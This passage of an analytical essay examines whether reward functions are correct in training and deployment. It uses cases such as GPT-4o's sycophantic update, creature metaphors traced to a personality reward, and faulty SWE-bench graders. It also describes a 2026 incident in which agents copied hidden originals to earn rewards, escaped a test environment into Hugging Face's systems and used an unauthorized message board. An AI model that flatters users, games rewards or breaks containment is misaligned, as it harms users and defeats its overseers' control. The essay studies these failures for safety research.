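EPIC and STARC can confirm that a reward is correct on all states only if someone already knows the intended reward on all states. A designer who knows the intended reward could usually train on it directly. Researchers can still use these measures to find which learning methods tend to produce accurate rewards, then apply those methods to tasks where the intended reward is unknown.

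States that people score in ReQueST count as visited under the definition used here, even if they are only hypothetical. The method therefore makes visited-state correctness a stricter test, because the reward has to be right in more states, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the reward is right in the remaining ones.

He and Dragan's method comes closer to testing deployment correctness because it uses environments like those in deployment. But it selects the most informative environments, not a random sample. If a reward fails in 30 of 100 selected environments, its failure rate in deployment could be 30% or one in a million. If it fails in none of them, the usual calculation for a test without failures doesn't apply. To estimate the failure rate in deployment, a designer still needs a separate random sample from deployment and someone who can judge it. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient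 has the same limitation unless the trajectories come from the policy's own behaviour in deployment.

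## Records from deployed systems

When a system fails in use, its developers can make two checks that were not possible before. They can look up how the reward scored similar outputs in training, which tests visited-state correctness. They can also run the old reward on the bad output and on the one the designers would have preferred. If the bad output scores higher, the reward was wrong in that deployment state and therefore not correct on all states. If it scores lower, the reward was correct in that state and the system had learned something else.

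Both checks require the training data or the reward itself, and companies seldom publish either. Outsiders usually have only the developer's description.

### A harmful answer with three possible histories

Shah and colleagues call InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting a "possible example" of goal misgeneralization. The model's suggestions included befriending or bribing an employee. GPT-3, an earlier model without the same fine-tuning, had responded to the same question with a list of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. Fine-tuning evidently taught the model to give informative answers, but it is harder to tell whether it also taught the model to give them to people who want to steal.

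Training may have included few harmful questions, the raters may have preferred harmful advice to a refusal, or they may have disagreed with one another. Even if they disagreed, their ratings could have pushed the model toward either response. Under the usual formula for comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, if 60% of raters preferred the advice, its learned reward would be log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, higher than the refusal's, and if 40% preferred it, its reward would be about 0.4 lower.

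Someone with the comparison data could count the harmful questions and tally the raters' choices. Shah and colleagues had only a guess from one of InstructGPT's developers, in a private message.

The data alone might not settle the question either, because OpenAI's intention is unclear. OpenAI wanted a model that was helpful, truthful and harmless, but it told raters to put helpfulness first. If that instruction expressed the intended reward, a rater who preferred the advice made no mistake. But if harmlessness should have come first, the instruction was wrong, and so was the feedback from raters who followed it.

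### A new signal in GPT-4o's reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

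OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

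For example, suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. With 90% of the weight on the primary signal, the honest answer scores higher, 0.60 to 0.45. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. Only the weights have changed, so a designer who checks each signal separately will miss the problem. OpenAI reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

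If this explanation is right, the combined reward favoured the wrong answers during training and failed visited-state correctness. The intention is clearer than it was for InstructGPT, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no scores for training answers. The reward may instead have favoured only mild agreeableness in training, which the model then extended to people who were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI could test this by running the combined reward on the sycophantic answers, but it doesn't mention such a test in its account.

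Outsiders can't be sure how OpenAI had used thumbs ratings before. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes this feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, took OpenAI's longer account, published a few days later, to mean that the company had never before added a reward based on it. Both may be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way. Lowe considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doesn't think people understand all the ways it can go wrong.

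Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Unlike most tests of rewards, the A/B test had the advantage of using real conversations from deployment. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, which were now also part of the reward. If users rate flattery too highly, the same mistake affects both training and testing, and a larger A/B test only measures more precisely how much users like the model. The uneasy testers were applying a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something.

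### Tracing a habit to one reward

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's release. "Nerdy", an optional personality, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The rate of goblin mentions was therefore about 78 times as high in Nerdy responses as in all others.

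The investigators took answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to score the creature answers higher. These scores encouraged the model to keep mentioning the creatures, but the comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves, since answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing the creatures and scoring the same answers again would help to show whether the words mattered.

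OpenAI applied this reward only to answers with the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers. The reward was misspecified because it encouraged the habit in the states it covered. The model then failed to generalize as intended, carrying the habit into states where the reward never applied.

The habit may also have passed from one model to the next. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for later fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's examples. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned these creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did. An investigator who looked only at the rewards from a model's own training could miss a cause that came from an older model's answers.

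It is less clear that any single score was wrong. OpenAI says that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, and that the problem was how frequent they became. A reward that scores one answer at a time does not measure how often the model has made the same joke to other people. The intended reward here depends partly on the model's behaviour as a whole, so a person checking the scores one by one might approve all of them.

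### Automatic graders checked case by case

OpenAI's audits of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, show how often an automatic grader can be wrong on the cases it was built for. Both benchmarks give a model a task from a real software project and run tests on the code it writes. Developers use these benchmarks to measure models, and OpenAI doesn't say in the audits that anyone has used the graders as training rewards, but developers also use tests of this kind as rewards.

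SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct program didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description, so correct programs that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

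These faulty problems, about 82 of them, make up 16% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the engineers did not review the other 362 problems. The audit was also much better at finding correct programs that failed the tests than incorrect programs that passed, because it selected problems on which a strong model often failed.

The later audit of SWE-bench Pro found both tests that pass incomplete work and tests that reject valid work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, of which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken and human engineers judged 249 to be. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault the engineers cited most often was tests that let incomplete work pass, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. *SWE-bench Pro is even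 worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That estimate is lower, but it covers only ambiguous tasks and overly narrow tests, not tests that accept incomplete work.

These percentages don't measure the share of scores that are wrong, because a test that requires one function name still correctly fails a program that doesn't work. If a test rejects every correct program, 10% of its scores are wrong when 10% of the submitted programs are correct, and 80% are wrong when a better model writes correct programs 80% of the time. The same test therefore becomes less accurate as the model improves.

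A faulty test can also favour the wrong skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A reward based on these tests would favour a model that remembered the original solution over one that wrote an equally good program of its own.

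### Training rewards and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, so the models were not in customers' hands. Outsiders at first had to guess whether training was involved. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) inferred from OpenAI's use of the words "training run" and "reward signal" in a talk that the trouble had begun while the company was training a new model.

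In a technical report published in August, OpenAI described its review of millions of records from past training and evaluation. The company found that agents had sometimes received positive rewards for completing training tasks in ways it had not intended. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. This sort of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. By OpenAI's own account, the reward was wrong on some of the states visited in training.

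The contribution of these rewards to the attack is less certain. If the rewards encouraged cheating, we would expect an increase during training, but a model may also find more opportunities to cheat as it becomes more capable. OpenAI does not report repeating the training with the faulty rewards corrected, which would help separate these explanations. The evaluation was also unusual because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorized message board.

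OpenAI adds that it often wants agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to tell them from cheating during training. Its reviewers also knew from the attack what to look for, so they may have rejected some answers that a careful reviewer would have accepted at the time.

In tests after the incident, OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The rate in the evaluation is therefore a poor estimate of how often the same trained model would do so when customers use it.

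The outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), could not confirm any of these findings about training. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The scope of their work did not include earlier incidents from training or checking OpenAI's own report. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

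METR and OpenAI also disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. An agent that seeks the answers and one that seeks the scorer's approval could earn the same rewards in training, so the training scores might not show which interpretation is right.

In July, METR had published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough investigation, they would also remove parts of the training data and study the effect on the model. Only this last experiment would directly test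 whether particular rewards had caused the behaviour. OpenAI's report gives readers much less evidence. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes it for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning.

### Private data and selected failures

Even reviewers with good access may be unable to publish what they find. METR's researchers saw a great deal of confidential material for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. Neither document is about rewards, but an outsider who wanted to publish training scores would probably face similar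 restrictions.

Investigators can also prove a reward wrong much more easily than they can prove it right, because one bad score shows that it failed visited-state correctness, while showing that it passed requires checking every score. If one score in 10,000 is wrong, a search through a million training records could find about 100 bad scores, whether or not they contributed to the system's failure. Investigators are therefore likely to blame the reward too often and to miss cases in which a system learned the wrong goal from correct scores.

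Another problem is that people investigate systems that have failed. Suppose developers train 900 systems on rewards that are correct on the visited states, and 9 fail. They train another 100 on faulty rewards, and 10 fail. The systems with faulty rewards failed ten times as often, but someone who studies only the 19 failures will find that nearly half had correct rewards, and may conclude that correctness makes little difference. To discover the difference in failure rates, the investigator would also need the training records of the 981 systems that worked, which their developers have little reason to examine.
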